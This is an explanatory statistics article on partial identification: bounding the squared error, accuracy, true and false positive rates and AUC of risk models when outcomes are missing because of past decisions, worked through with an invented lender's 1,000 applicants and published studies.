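# Bounding the accuracy of a predictive model when outcomes are missing and confounding is limited

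## Why recorded outcomes can misstate a model's accuracy

A risk model is a formula, usually built with machine learning, that estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome from a person's recorded data. Lenders use such models to predict default, courts to predict misconduct before trial, and hospitals to predict whether a test would find disease. Analysts judge a model by comparing its predictions with what happened in past cases. In all of these settings, however, someone's earlier decision determined whether the outcome was observed. For example, a bank learns whether a person repays a loan only if it lends to them.

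Accuracy among people with recorded outcomes may differ from accuracy among everyone the model will score. Machine-learning researchers call a recorded outcome a label, and Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A common response is to assume that the missing outcomes resemble the recorded ones. A more cautious approach is to assume only a limit on how far the two may differ, then calculate the lowest and highest accuracy possible within that limit. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy derived these bounds for a wide range of accuracy measures in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022).

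### Decisions that hide outcomes

In consumer lending, the recorded traits, such as income and credit history, come from the application. The outcome is recorded only if the bank offers the loan and the applicant accepts the terms. In bail, only a defendant whom the judge releases can miss a hearing or be arrested again. In medicine, a patient has a result for a cardiac stress test or a lab test only if a doctor orders it. In hiring, tax audits and child protection, whether an outcome is recorded also depends on someone's decision.

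Outcomes can be unknown for a large share of patients. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered under continued treatment, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or because another fatal complication came first. Earlier researchers often counted such patients as bad outcomes, so their models mostly learned to predict when doctors stop treatment. Shen and colleagues instead had three to five experts estimate each of these patients' chances of recovery. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave substantially different probabilities for the others, who made up more than half the cohort. The experts' estimates are not actual outcomes, so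 this comparison cannot show which model is right, but it does show that models can perform similarly on known outcomes and still disagree about the remaining patients.

### Notation, and a thousand loan applications

X denotes the recorded traits of a case, and x denotes a particular value of them. D equals 1 for a selected case, meaning one whose outcome the past decision revealed, and 0 for an unselected case. Y\* is the true outcome, the one a case would show if selected. Here it is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The data file contains D × Y\*, which equals Y\* for a selected case and 0 for an unselected case. The 0 for an unselected case is a placeholder, and an analyst who reads it as repayment treats every rejected applicant as a good borrower.

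Five quantities do most of the work, each a function of the traits x:

- The selection probability π1(x) is the share of cases with traits x that past decision makers selected, and π0(x) = 1 − π1(x) is the share they did not.
- The observed risk μ1(x) is the outcome rate among selected cases.
- The unselected risk p0(x) is the outcome rate among unselected cases, which appears nowhere in the data.
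- The true risk μ\*(x) is the rate among all cases: μ\*(x) = π1(x)μ1(x) + π0(x)p0(x).
- The confounding function δ(x) = p0(x) − μ1(x) is the gap between unselected and selected cases with the same traits. Substituting it into the line above gives μ\*(x) = μ1(x) + π0(x)δ(x).

An invented lender makes this concrete. It has 1,000 past applicants, whom the recorded traits divide into two strata.

| | Stratum A | Stratum B |
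|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Selection probability π1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Funded applicants | 480 | 160 |
| Defaults among them | 48 | 48 |
| Observed risk μ1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Unfunded applicants | 120 | 240 |
| Unselected risk p0 | unknown | unknown |
| Model's score | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Flagged as high risk | no | yes |

We measure accuracy in two ways. The squared error is the average of (score − outcome)², so lower is better. The true positive rate is the share of defaulters the model flags.

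The easiest option for the lender is to compute the squared error and the true positive rate on the 640 funded applicants. In stratum A, each defaulter contributes (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 to the squared error and each repayer contributes 0.01, so the average is 0.09 at a 10% default rate. The same calculation gives 0.21 in stratum B. Weighted by the 480 and 160 funded applicants, the overall squared error is 0.12. The flagged stratum contains 48 of the 96 defaulters, so the true positive rate is 0.50.

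### Differences in recorded traits

The funded applicants are not a representative sample of all applicants. Stratum B makes up 40% of applicants but only 25% of funded applicants, and the model's predictions are less certain in that stratum. The lender can correct this part of the problem because it knows who applied and how often it funded each kind of applicant.

Reweighting corrects this by counting each funded applicant as 1/π1(x) applicants. A funded person in stratum A counts as 1.25 people and a funded person in stratum B as 2.5, which restores the original 600 and 400. The 48 defaults in A become 60, and the 48 in B become 120. The squared error rises to 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.138, and the true positive rate rises to 120/180, or 0.667. The lender's first figures therefore made the model look more accurate than it is by squared error, but worse at catching defaulters.

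Reweighting needs overlap, the condition that every kind of case had a real chance of selection; formally, π1(x) stays above a fixed positive number. If the lender had funded nobody in stratum B, there would be no observed risk for B and the weight would be one divided by zero. If it had funded four people, each would stand for a hundred, and the estimate would depend on four outcomes. Overlap often fails when a model's own cut-off decides which cases are selected. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a study of models whose use changes the population they predict, includes an example in which the deployed model accepts only one type of case, and everyone of that type has the same outcome. Retraining on accepted cases alone can then produce a model arbitrarily far from the one that would remain best on the population its own use creates.

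### Differences nobody recorded

The reweighted figures are correct only if, within each stratum, unfunded applicants would have defaulted as often as funded ones. This assumption, called no unobserved confounding, is that p0(x) = μ1(x), or δ(x) = 0, for every x. Authors also call it selection on observables, ignorability or, in the missing-data literature, missing at random. It fails when something that influenced both the decision and the outcome was not recorded.

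Loan officers, judges and doctors routinely see things that are not in the record. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, give the example of a doctor who notices how much pain a patient is in or how sick they look. Reweighting can adjust for the patient's symptoms, which may be recorded, but not for the doctor's impression.

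There is some direct evidence of how much unrecorded information can matter. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, modelled heart-attack risk from 246,265 emergency visits to one large hospital. Their main model left out electrocardiograms, the heart tracings that emergency doctors read at the bedside, because only some patients had them on file. When they added the tracings for those patients, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, and for all the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. Doctors seem to have often decided against testing because of information that the main model lacked.

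Decision makers do not always choose well. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also followed the untested patients whom their model rated high-risk, and within thirty days these patients had major cardiac events at rates above the thresholds at which clinical guidelines call for testing. Decision makers in the same hospital had private information and also made errors. An analyst who knows only that humans made the selection therefore knows little about the size of δ(x) and cannot be sure of its sign.

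In the lending example, the lender did not fund 120 people in stratum A. Their files looked good, so a loan officer who declined them may have noticed a problem in the interview. Suppose 40% of them would have defaulted, while funded and unfunded applicants in stratum B default at the same rate. Stratum A then contains 96 would-be defaulters out of 600. The squared error over all 1,000 applicants is 0.167 rather than 0.138, and the true positive rate is 120/216, or 0.556, rather than 0.667. The data file would be the same in either case: 480 loans with 48 defaults in A, 160 with 48 in B, and 360 blanks. Any statistic computed from it would also be the same, so the lender cannot use these data to test the assumption that funded and unfunded applicants in the same stratum default at the same rate, and adding more applicants would not help.

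These 120 people also matter in practice, because a lender that followed the model would lend to them without knowing whether they would repay, and would decline the 160 funded people in stratum B, whose repayment it can look up. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, reports the same asymmetry from consulting for a microlending company. The company had repayment data to check the AI system where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more lenient, because those loans had never been made. A lender that wants to widen access to credit therefore has the least evidence about the people it wants to reach.

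Only information from outside the dataset can narrow the range of possible outcome rates among untested people. Balachandar and colleagues had data on 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large health study. About 51% had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. Published incidence figures suggested a rate of about 2% for the whole group. If so, the rate among the untested must be near 1%, a third of the rate among the tested. These two averages don't show how much of the gap reflects recorded traits, such as family history, and how much reflects unrecorded ones.

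### Point and partial identification

The terms for this problem come from econometrics. Data and assumptions together point-identify a quantity if, with unlimited data, only one value would be compatible with them. They partially identify it if they would rule out some values but leave more than one. The remaining values form the identified set, and when that set is an interval, its endpoints are the bounds.

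Of the 400 applicants in stratum B, 48 defaulted, 112 repaid, and 240 have no recorded outcome. Without any assumptions, the identified set for the true risk runs from 0.12, if all 240 would have repaid, to 0.72, if all would have defaulted. Assuming no unobserved confounding narrows it to 0.30, the default rate among the 160 applicants with recorded outcomes. The same reasoning applies to squared error and the true positive rate, though the arithmetic for the true positive rate takes more care.

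Bounds are sharp if they cannot be narrowed without another assumption. The interval from 0.12 to 0.72 is sharp because some pattern of missing outcomes would produce each value in it (up to rounding to whole people). B's risk also lies between 0 and 1, but that range ignores the 160 recorded outcomes. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconomics with Partial Identification*, calls a looser range like this an outer region. Outer regions are often easier to derive and sometimes suffice, but a reader who mistakes one for the sharp range will underestimate how informative the data are.

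Collecting more cases reduces sampling error and narrows a confidence interval, but it does not narrow the identified set, the range of accuracy values that the assumptions leave possible.

### From Manski's bounds to risk models

Molinari traces bounding to statisticians such as Corrado Gini, who in 1921 bounded the slope of a regression line fitted to mismeasured data. The economist Charles Manski began developing the approach systematically in 1989, and his worst-case bounds for missing outcomes follow the reasoning just applied to stratum B. Manski recommended first finding what the data imply alone, then adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the bounds. By 2003 these assumptions included a cap on the difference between the average outcomes of selected and unselected cases, but the cap did not account for recorded traits.

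Statisticians working on sensitivity analysis started with an assumption strong enough to give a single answer, then examined how the answer changes as the assumption is loosened. In 2006 Tan proposed the marginal sensitivity model, which uses one number to limit how much an unrecorded factor can change the odds of selection. Tan recognised that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, could compute the resulting range of estimates, but did not account for sampling error. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) addressed sampling error, and *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) studied sharp bounds under the same kind of model. This work mainly concerned the effects of treatments, not the accuracy of predictive models.

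*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a technique called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges release more defendants than others to compare a model with human decision makers without filling in missing outcomes. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, estimated a model's squared error over all cases. They allowed for confounders that the model cannot use when it makes predictions, but required the historical data to contain all of them.

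Rambachan and colleagues combined these ideas in a paper first released in September 2022. They limited δ(x) directly, let the limit vary with the recorded traits, and worked out what it implies for measures of accuracy. Setting the limit to zero gives the reweighted figures, removing it gives Manski's worst case, and most of the usable answers lie between the two.

Recent papers still rely on the assumption of no unobserved confounding. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) uses it to estimate how a model will perform in a new place, where the mix of cases differs and outcomes are not yet available. The formula weights each case by how much more common its traits are in the new place, multiplied by 1/π1(x) to correct for selection. If the invented lender opened in a region where 70% of applicants belonged to stratum B, each funded B applicant would count (0.7/0.4)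 × 2.5 = 4.375 times, and the squared error would be 0.174. In experiments that included intensive-care records, this estimator tracked the true error better than methods that handled only selection or only the change of population. It requires that selection depend only on recorded traits and that the default rate for given traits be the same in the new place. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that neither condition can be tested directly, though overlap can be tested in part.

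Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness that any algorithm could reach with given inputs, rather than the accuracy of one model. They note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, and that accuracy computed from recorded outcomes alone may misrepresent true performance. When they leave selection unrestricted, they obtain sharp bounds for one pairing of accuracy and fairness measures. To get a single answer for any measure, they too must assume overlap and no unobserved confounding.

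## Turning a limit on missing risk into bounds on performance

The lender cannot learn the unselected risk p0(x), but may be willing to assume that it lies between a lower limit L(x) and an upper limit U(x). Whether these limits are reasonable depends on the setting. An analyst who has chosen the limits can find the lowest and highest possible values of any accuracy measure by calculation alone.

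Limits on p0(x) first become limits on the true risk μ\*(x), because the data supply everything else in its formula:

- lowest true risk: μL(x) = π1(x)μ1(x) + π0(x)L(x)
- highest true risk: μU(x) = π1(x)μ1(x) + π0(x)U(x)

The lending example uses two pairs of limits on p0(x). The first pair, 0 and 1, requires no assumptions because every default rate lies between them. The second pair is half and twice the observed risk μ1(x).

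| | Stratum A | Stratum B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed risk μ1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| μ\* when p0 is between 0 and 1 | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.72 |
| p0 between half and twice μ1 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| μ\* when p0 is between half and twice μ1 | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.21 to 0.48 |

Stratum B has the wider range in both cases, mainly because the lender funded only 40% of the applicants in that stratum. Where μ1(x) is above one half, 2μ1(x) is more than 1, so the analyst has to cap the upper limit at 1.

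### Measures that average over all cases

Many accuracy measures are averages over all cases of something that depends on the score and the outcome. Rambachan and colleagues write them all in one form:

performance = E[β0(X) + β1(X)Y\*]

E means the average over all cases, selected or not. β0(x) is what a case with traits x contributes if its outcome is 0, and β1(x) is how much that contribution changes if the outcome is 1 instead. The analyst knows both, because they depend only on the recorded traits and the model.

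For example, the squared error is (s − Y\*)² = s² − 2sY\* + Y\*², where s is the model's score s(x). Since Y\* is 0 or 1, Y\*² equals Y\*, so this equals s² + (1 − 2s)Y\*. The other measures use f(x), which is 1 for a flagged case and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | β0(x) | β1(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | s(x)² | 1 − 2s(x) |
| Accuracy (share of cases classified correctly) | 1 − f(x) | 2f(x) − 1 |
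| Calibration in a score band (outcome rate among cases in the band) | 0 | 1 ÷ share of cases in the band, or 0 outside it |
| Precision (outcome rate among flagged cases) | 0 | f(x) ÷ share of cases flagged |
| Failure rate (share of all cases that are unflagged and have the outcome) | 0 | 1 − f(x) |

The lender knows the denominators of calibration and precision exactly, because the model can score every applicant, funded or not, which shows how many fall in a band or get flagged. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the failure rate for bail, where a failure is a defendant whom a rule would release and who would then miss court or be arrested again.

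### The sign rule

Among cases with the same traits, the average of Y\* is μ\*(x), so performance equals E[β0(X) + β1(X)μ\*(X)]. The only unknown left is p0(x), inside μ\*(x). Raising p0(x) raises the measure where β1(x) is positive and lowers it where β1(x) is negative. To find the highest possible value, the analyst therefore uses the upper limit wherever β1(x) is positive and the lower limit elsewhere:

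highest performance = E[β0(X) + β1(X)m(X)], where m(x) = μU(x) if β1(x) > 0 and μL(x) otherwise.

Swapping μU and μL gives the lowest value.

In the example, β1 for squared error is 1 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.8 in stratum A and 1 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.4 in stratum B. Weighting the strata by their shares of applicants gives

squared error = 0.042 + 0.48 × (true risk in A) + 0.16 × (true risk in B).

Both coefficients are positive, so squared error is highest when the true risk is highest in both strata. If p0 is between 0 and 1, squared error lies in [0.100, 0.292]. If p0 is between half of μ1 and twice μ1, it lies in [0.119, 0.176]. Setting p0 equal to μ1 gives the reweighted figure of 0.138.

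A default in stratum A counts as an error, because the model did not flag the applicant, so β1 is −1. A default in stratum B counts as a correct prediction, so β1 is +1. The highest accuracy therefore combines the lowest true risk in A with the highest in B, giving 0.6 × 0.91 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.738. The lowest accuracy combines the highest risk in A with the lowest in B, giving 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.612. Setting every missing risk to its upper limit would not give the lowest accuracy.

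The sign of β1(x) can also change within one measure. Rambachan and colleagues assessed a credit score on 372,346 personal-loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. They assumed that unfunded applicants would default at least as often as funded applicants with the same recorded traits, and at most twice as often. The score's squared error then lay between 0.138 and 0.182, compared with 0.143 if the two default rates were equal. The lower bound is below 0.143, even though the assumption can only add defaults, because β1(x) = 1 − 2s(x) is negative for applications scored above one half, where extra defaults reduce the squared error.

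### Where the width comes from

Subtracting the lowest value from the highest gives the width of the bounds:

width = E[|β1(X)| × π0(X) × (U(X) − L(X))].

A group of cases widens the bounds if many of its members are unselected, the limits on their risk are far apart, and their outcomes strongly affect the measure. A case scored 0.5, for example, has a squared error of 0.25 whatever its outcome. With p0 between half and twice μ1, stratum A adds 0.014 to the width of the squared-error bounds and stratum B adds 0.043. Learning more about unfunded applicants in B would therefore narrow the bounds most.

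If we bound accuracy without any assumption, |β1| and U − L both equal 1 everywhere, so the width of the bounds equals the share of unselected cases. The lender left 36% of applicants unfunded, and its model's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.84. At the Australian bank, where about two-thirds of applications were unfunded, the bounds would be about 0.67 wide.

Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, computed such assumption-free ranges by supposing first that every missing label agrees with the classifier and then that every one disagrees. This procedure finds the two extremes for accuracy, precision and the true positive rate. They tried it with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels missing at random and concluded that the ranges were too loose to help practitioners. They instead propose drawing each missing label at random many times, using an estimated probability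 for that case, and reporting the resulting distribution of the measure.

The method needs p0(x), the outcome rate among unlabelled cases with traits x. It estimates this rate with a calibrated model, one whose predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In the experiments, the distribution was usually in about the right place, even when a label's value affected whether it was missing. However, the lender has no outcomes for unfunded applicants to check the estimates against. Setting a limit on p0(x) is a compromise between filling in a single value for each case and assuming nothing.

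### What makes the bounds sharp

Each end of the interval is the value of the measure for some p0(x) that fits both the data and the limits. As p0(x) changes gradually from one such function to the other, the measure takes every value in between, so all of these values are consistent with the data and the limits.

The interval is sharp only under the assumption the analyst made. The sign rule chooses p0(x) separately for each x, which is correct when the limits also apply separately to each x. Suppose the lender also learned from an outside source that 18% of all applicants would default if funded. A high default rate in stratum A would then require a low one in stratum B, so the two rates could not both reach their upper limits. With p0 still between half and twice μ1, the squared error would lie between 0.136 and 0.143. The sign rule would still give [0.119, 0.176], which would now be an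 outer region, meaning that it is correct but wider than necessary.

A value inside the bounds is not evidence that the limits hold, because patterns of missing outcomes that the limits exclude can produce the same overall figure as patterns they allow. In the earlier scenario where 40% of the unfunded applicants in stratum A would have defaulted, p0 was four times μ1, outside the allowed range of half to twice μ1. The squared error in that scenario was 0.167, which still falls within [0.119, 0.176].

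### True and false positive rates

Unlike precision, the true positive rate has an unknown denominator, because nobody knows how many unfunded applicants would have defaulted. In terms of the true risk,

true positive rate = E[f(X)μ\*(X)] ÷ E[μ\*(X)].

Bounding the numerator and denominator of the true positive rate separately does not work, because it assumes that the flagged stratum, B, has its highest default rate in the numerator and its lowest in the denominator. With p0 between half and twice μ1, there are at most 192 defaulters in stratum B per 1,000 applicants, and at least 138 defaulters overall. Dividing 192 by 138 gives a true positive rate of 1.39, which is impossible.

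Separating the defaulters into flagged and unflagged solves the problem. If F is the number of flagged defaulters and M the number the model misses, the true positive rate is F ÷ (F + M). Raising F always increases this fraction, and raising M always decreases it. The highest rate therefore occurs when every flagged case has its highest risk and every unflagged case its lowest:

highest true positive rate = E[f(X)μU(X)] ÷ (E[f(X)μU(X)] + E[(1 − f(X))μL(X)]).

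Swapping μU and μL gives the lowest rate. In the example, the highest rate is 192 ÷ (192 + 54) = 0.780 and the lowest is 84 ÷ (84 + 72) = 0.538.

The false positive rate is the share of people who would repay whom the model flags. Its formula replaces μ\*(x) with 1 − μ\*(x), so the limits work in the opposite direction. The highest false positive rate occurs when flagged cases have their lowest risk and unflagged cases their highest:

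highest false positive rate = E[f(X)(1 − μL(X))] ÷ (E[f(X)(1 − μL(X))] + E[(1 − f(X))(1 − μU(X))]).

This gives 316 ÷ (316 + 528) = 0.374. The lowest value is 208 ÷ (208 + 546) = 0.276.

The table compares the lender's possible answers for the same model.

| Measure | Funded applicants only | p0 equal to μ1 | p0 between half and twice μ1 | p0 between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.120 | 0.138 | 0.119 to 0.176 | 0.100 to 0.292 |
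| Accuracy | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.612 to 0.738 | 0.480 to 0.840 |
| Precision | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.210 to 0.480 | 0.120 to 0.720 |
| True positive rate | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.538 to 0.780 | 0.222 to 0.857 |
| False positive rate | 0.206 | 0.341 | 0.276 to 0.374 | 0.169 to 0.449 |

The funded-only true positive rate of 0.50 is outside its range of 0.538 to 0.780, and the funded-only accuracy and false positive rate are also outside their ranges. Stratum B is underrepresented among funded applicants, and no default rate within the limits would produce any of these values for all 1,000 applicants. The funded-only squared error is inside its range by only about 0.001, but it also describes only the funded applicants.

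### Rates that cannot occur together

A reader might take the two ranges to mean that any true positive rate from 0.538 to 0.780 can accompany any false positive rate from 0.276 to 0.374. Most such pairs are impossible. The model flags 40% of applicants, and everyone it flags is either a defaulter or a repayer, so

0.4 = (default rate × true positive rate) + (repayment rate × false positive rate),

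where both the default rate and the repayment rate refer to all applicants.

The assumption about missing outcomes that gives the highest true positive rate also gives the lowest false positive rate, because both require high risk among flagged cases and low risk among the rest. The best pair, 0.780 and 0.276, is therefore possible, as is the worst pair, 0.538 and 0.374, but a true positive rate of 0.780 cannot occur with a false positive rate of 0.374. The possible pairs form a narrow strip between the best pair and the worst. If the lender knew that exactly 18% of applicants would default, the strip would shrink to a line segment with true positive rates from 0.60 to 0.70.

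Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, found the same shape for medical tests, which developers usually evaluate against a reference test that also makes mistakes. If researchers know the reference test's error rates exactly, the medical test's possible pairs of true positive and true negative rates form a line segment. If they know the error rates only approximately, the possible pairs form a collection of such segments.

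Obradović applied this to a widely used COVID-19 antigen test. Comparisons with laboratory PCR tests had suggested that the antigen test missed 8.3% of infections in interim results and 15.4% in final results. If PCR itself misses 10% of infections and gives no false positives, the antigen test missed between 20% and 23.9%. Both published figures are outside that range, as the funded-only true positive rate is outside the lender's range.

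### Averages of a score among true positives

Some measures use the score itself and not a yes-or-no flag. The generalized true positive rate is the average score among people who do have the outcome:

E[s(X) | Y\* = 1] = E[s(X)μ\*(X)] ÷ E[μ\*(X)].

A useful model gives defaulters high scores, so a higher value is better. As before, the unknown p0(x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Both are linear in p0(x), so finding the highest or lowest value of this ratio is a linear-fractional program.

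Suppose the highest possible average is λ. Then E[s(X)μ\*(X)] ≤ λE[μ\*(X)] for every allowed p0(x), or equivalently E[(s(X) − λ)μ\*(X)] ≤ 0, with equality for the p0(x) that reaches the highest average. That p0(x) therefore maximises E[(s(X) − λ)μ\*(X)]. This is an ordinary average with β1(x) = s(x) − λ, so the sign rule applies. Cases scored above λ get their upper limit and cases scored below λ get their lower limit. The yes-or-no version is the special case where flagged cases score 1 and unflagged cases score 0, with λ between them.

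The remaining difficulty is that λ is both the answer and the cut-off needed to find it. For example, suppose a new version of the lender's model splits stratum B into halves, B1 and B2. The lender funded 40% of each half, but B2's funded applicants defaulted twice as often as B1's.

| | A | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Funded | 480 | 80 | 80 |
| Defaults among funded | 48 | 16 | 32 |
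| New model's score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Fewest defaulters if all were funded | 54 | 28 | 56 |
| Most defaulters if all were funded | 72 | 64 | 128 |

The last two rows again place p0 between half and twice μ1. If p0 equals μ1, the average score among defaulters is 0.256, which serves as the first guess for λ. Only B2 scores above 0.256, so B2 gets its upper limit of 128 defaulters, while A and B1 get their lower limits of 54 and 28. The average becomes 0.296. B2 is still the only group scoring above this value, so the calculation stops and 0.296 is the upper bound. For the lower bound, groups scoring below λ get their upper limits and the rest get their lower limits. The lower bound is 0.221, with 72 defaulters in A, 64 in B1 and 56 in B2.

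When there are many different scores, Rambachan and colleagues turn the problem into a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. They describe each p0(x) by its position between the limits, from 0 at L(x) to 1 at U(x). They divide every position by the ratio's denominator and treat 1 divided by the denominator as one more unknown. This step, the Charnes–Cooper transformation, turns the ratio into a plain sum and keeps the constraints linear. They also prove that the best solution always has the cut-off form just described, so the position never falls as the score rises.

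### ROC curves and the area under them

A model that produces scores can flag cases at many thresholds. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. Analysts often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, counting ties as half. A model that ranks people at random has an AUC of 0.5.

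Bounds on an ROC curve follow from the formulas for a single threshold. At each threshold, the best possible point has the highest true positive rate and the lowest false positive rate, and the worst possible point has the lowest true positive rate and the highest false positive rate. Joining the best points gives an upper curve and joining the worst points gives a lower one, and the true curve lies between them.

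*Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) uses a similar construction for another kind of missing label, where some positive cases are known and all other cases are unlabelled. At each position in the model's ranking, it finds the smallest and largest possible false positive rates and builds the upper and lower ROC curves from them. It then converts these into bounds on the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the true positive rate. The lender can also bound that curve directly, since the earlier formulas give precision and the true positive rate at every threshold.

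The original model has only two scores, so its ROC curve has one point between the corners. The area under the curve is (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) ÷ 2, which lies between 0.582 and 0.752 when p0 is between half and twice μ1. These bounds are sharp because a single assumption about the missing outcomes gives both the best true positive rate and the best false positive rate.

The new model has three scores, and its upper and lower curves each combine two thresholds:

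- If the lender flags only B2, the best point is a true positive rate of 0.610 and a false positive rate of 0.091. B1 is unflagged, so this point needs B1 to have its lowest number of defaulters, 28.
- If the lender flags both B1 and B2, the best point is 0.780 and 0.276. B1 is now flagged, so this point needs B1 to have its highest number, 64.

B1 cannot contain both 28 and 64 defaulters, so no single confounding function produces the whole upper curve. The lower curve has the same problem in reverse. The areas under the lower and upper curves, which are bounded one threshold at a time, are 0.589 and 0.801. Calculating the area for every allowed combination of defaulters gives a range of 0.603 to 0.787, so the threshold-by-threshold range is about 15% wider than necessary. The area is 0.690 when p0 equals μ1.

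The conflict affects every case whose score falls between two thresholds, because the case is flagged at one and not at the other. The conflict disappears if the outcomes of all such cases are observed. Otherwise, the threshold-by-threshold range contains every possible area under the curve, but its endpoints are usually unattainable.

Rambachan and colleagues calculated the area under each bounding curve for a subsample of applications to the Australian bank. They found an AUC of 0.637 if unfunded and funded applicants with the same traits would default equally often, and a range of 0.575 to 0.705 if unfunded applicants could default up to 1.5 times as often. The true AUC lies in that range if the second assumption holds. Using one confounding function for all thresholds could narrow the range but not widen it.

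Bounding the AUC is harder than the earlier calculations because the AUC is based on pairs of people, one who defaulted and one who repaid. Its formula therefore multiplies one unknown risk by another, and neither the sign rule nor the linear program can handle such products. With three groups, an analyst can search the possible combinations of risks, but with thousands of distinct scores, the search requires a specialized method.

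Dervovic and Cashmore's quick procedure, which sets every missing label to agree with the classifier, does not always find the highest possible AUC. Suppose the lender flags only B2 and assumes nothing about p0. The procedure then labels every unfunded applicant in B2 as a default and every unfunded applicant in A and B1 as repaid, which gives an AUC of 0.821. Labeling the unfunded applicants in B1 as defaults too raises the AUC to 0.851, even though those labels disagree with the classifier. The procedure can miss the maximum because it sets labels using the lender's threshold, when the best labels depend on how the groups rank against one another.

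*Sharp identification and finite-sample inference for AUC from binned data* (2026) bounds the AUC directly when the scores, not the outcomes, are incomplete. Records give only each score's bin, so the order of cases within a bin is lost. With six age bins, the AUC was 0.742 when cases in the same bin counted as ties, and the data were consistent with any value from 0.666 to 0.818. The paper then caps the total information the bins can hide and divides that cap among them to move the AUC as far as possible. A single allocation has to account for the whole AUC, so every value in the resulting interval is possible.

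The same consistency requirement arises when analysts compare a model with its alternatives. Liu and colleagues ask whether an existing algorithm could offer one of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and fairness by how similar the groups' rates of receiving a given decision are. The missing outcomes affect the accuracy of every algorithm, so judging the existing one under one guess about those outcomes and the alternatives under another could make a poor algorithm look acceptable. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the same guess to all of them, and reduce the check to an optimisation over a finite number of variables.

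## Limits on how far unselected cases may differ

The lending example used half and twice the observed risk μ1(x) as convenient limits on p0(x), but a lender needs a reason to believe them. The reason can be about outcomes. Unfunded applicants might default more often, if funded, than funded applicants with the same file, but not many times more often. The reason can also be about decisions. Loan officers might have noticed things missing from the file but had only a limited ability to tell future defaulters from future repayers. When the outcome is binary, a limit on decisions converts into a range for p0(x), so the earlier formulas still apply.

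### Limits on the outcome

The outcome-ratio limit, which Rambachan and colleagues call nonparametric outcome bounds, sets two multiples of the observed risk:

Γlow × μ1(x) ≤ p0(x) ≤ Γhigh × μ1(x).

The confounding function δ(x) then lies between (Γlow − 1)μ1(x) and (Γhigh − 1)μ1(x). Setting both multiples to 1 is equivalent to assuming no unobserved confounding. The multiples need not be symmetric. For the Australian bank, for example, they were 1 and 2.

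Researchers already made similar adjustments informally. Kleinberg and colleagues tested a bail model under several assumptions about how much more often detained defendants would have missed court than released ones. In consumer credit, analysts often scale up the default rate of accepted applicants and assign the result to rejected ones. The outcome-ratio limit makes the adjustment depend on recorded traits and gives a range instead of a single guess.

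An analyst who prefers percentage points can cap δ(x) itself. With a cap of ±10 points, p0 lies between 0 and 0.20 in stratum A and between 0.20 and 0.40 in stratum B. The choice between a cap and a ratio matters most for rare outcomes. If 1% of funded applicants defaulted, a limit of double that rate would allow up to 2% among the unfunded, while a ten-point cap would allow up to 11%.

The strength of a limit on the ratio depends on which outcome the analyst labels 1. In stratum A, 10% of funded applicants defaulted, and assuming that the unfunded default rate was between half and twice that gave a range of 0.05 to 0.20. If the lender instead modelled repayment and assumed that the unfunded repayment rate was between half and twice the funded rate of 0.90, the repayment rate could be from 0.45 to 1, and the default rate from 0 to 0.55. Limits on selection do not depend on the labelling because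 they cover both outcomes at once.

### Limits on selection

The marginal sensitivity model limits how much knowing a person's true outcome could change the odds that past decision makers selected them. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the odds of funding are 0.8/0.2 = 4 in stratum A and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 in stratum B. For a chosen Λ of at least 1, the model requires

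1/Λ ≤ (odds of selection given x and Y\*) ÷ (odds of selection given x) ≤ Λ,

both for cases with Y\* = 1 and for cases with Y\* = 0. With Λ = 1, the outcome has no bearing on selection once the recorded traits are known. With Λ = 2, the chance of funding in stratum B could be as low as 25% or as high as 57% among people who would default, and the same limits apply among people who would repay. In stratum A the limits are 67% and 89%.

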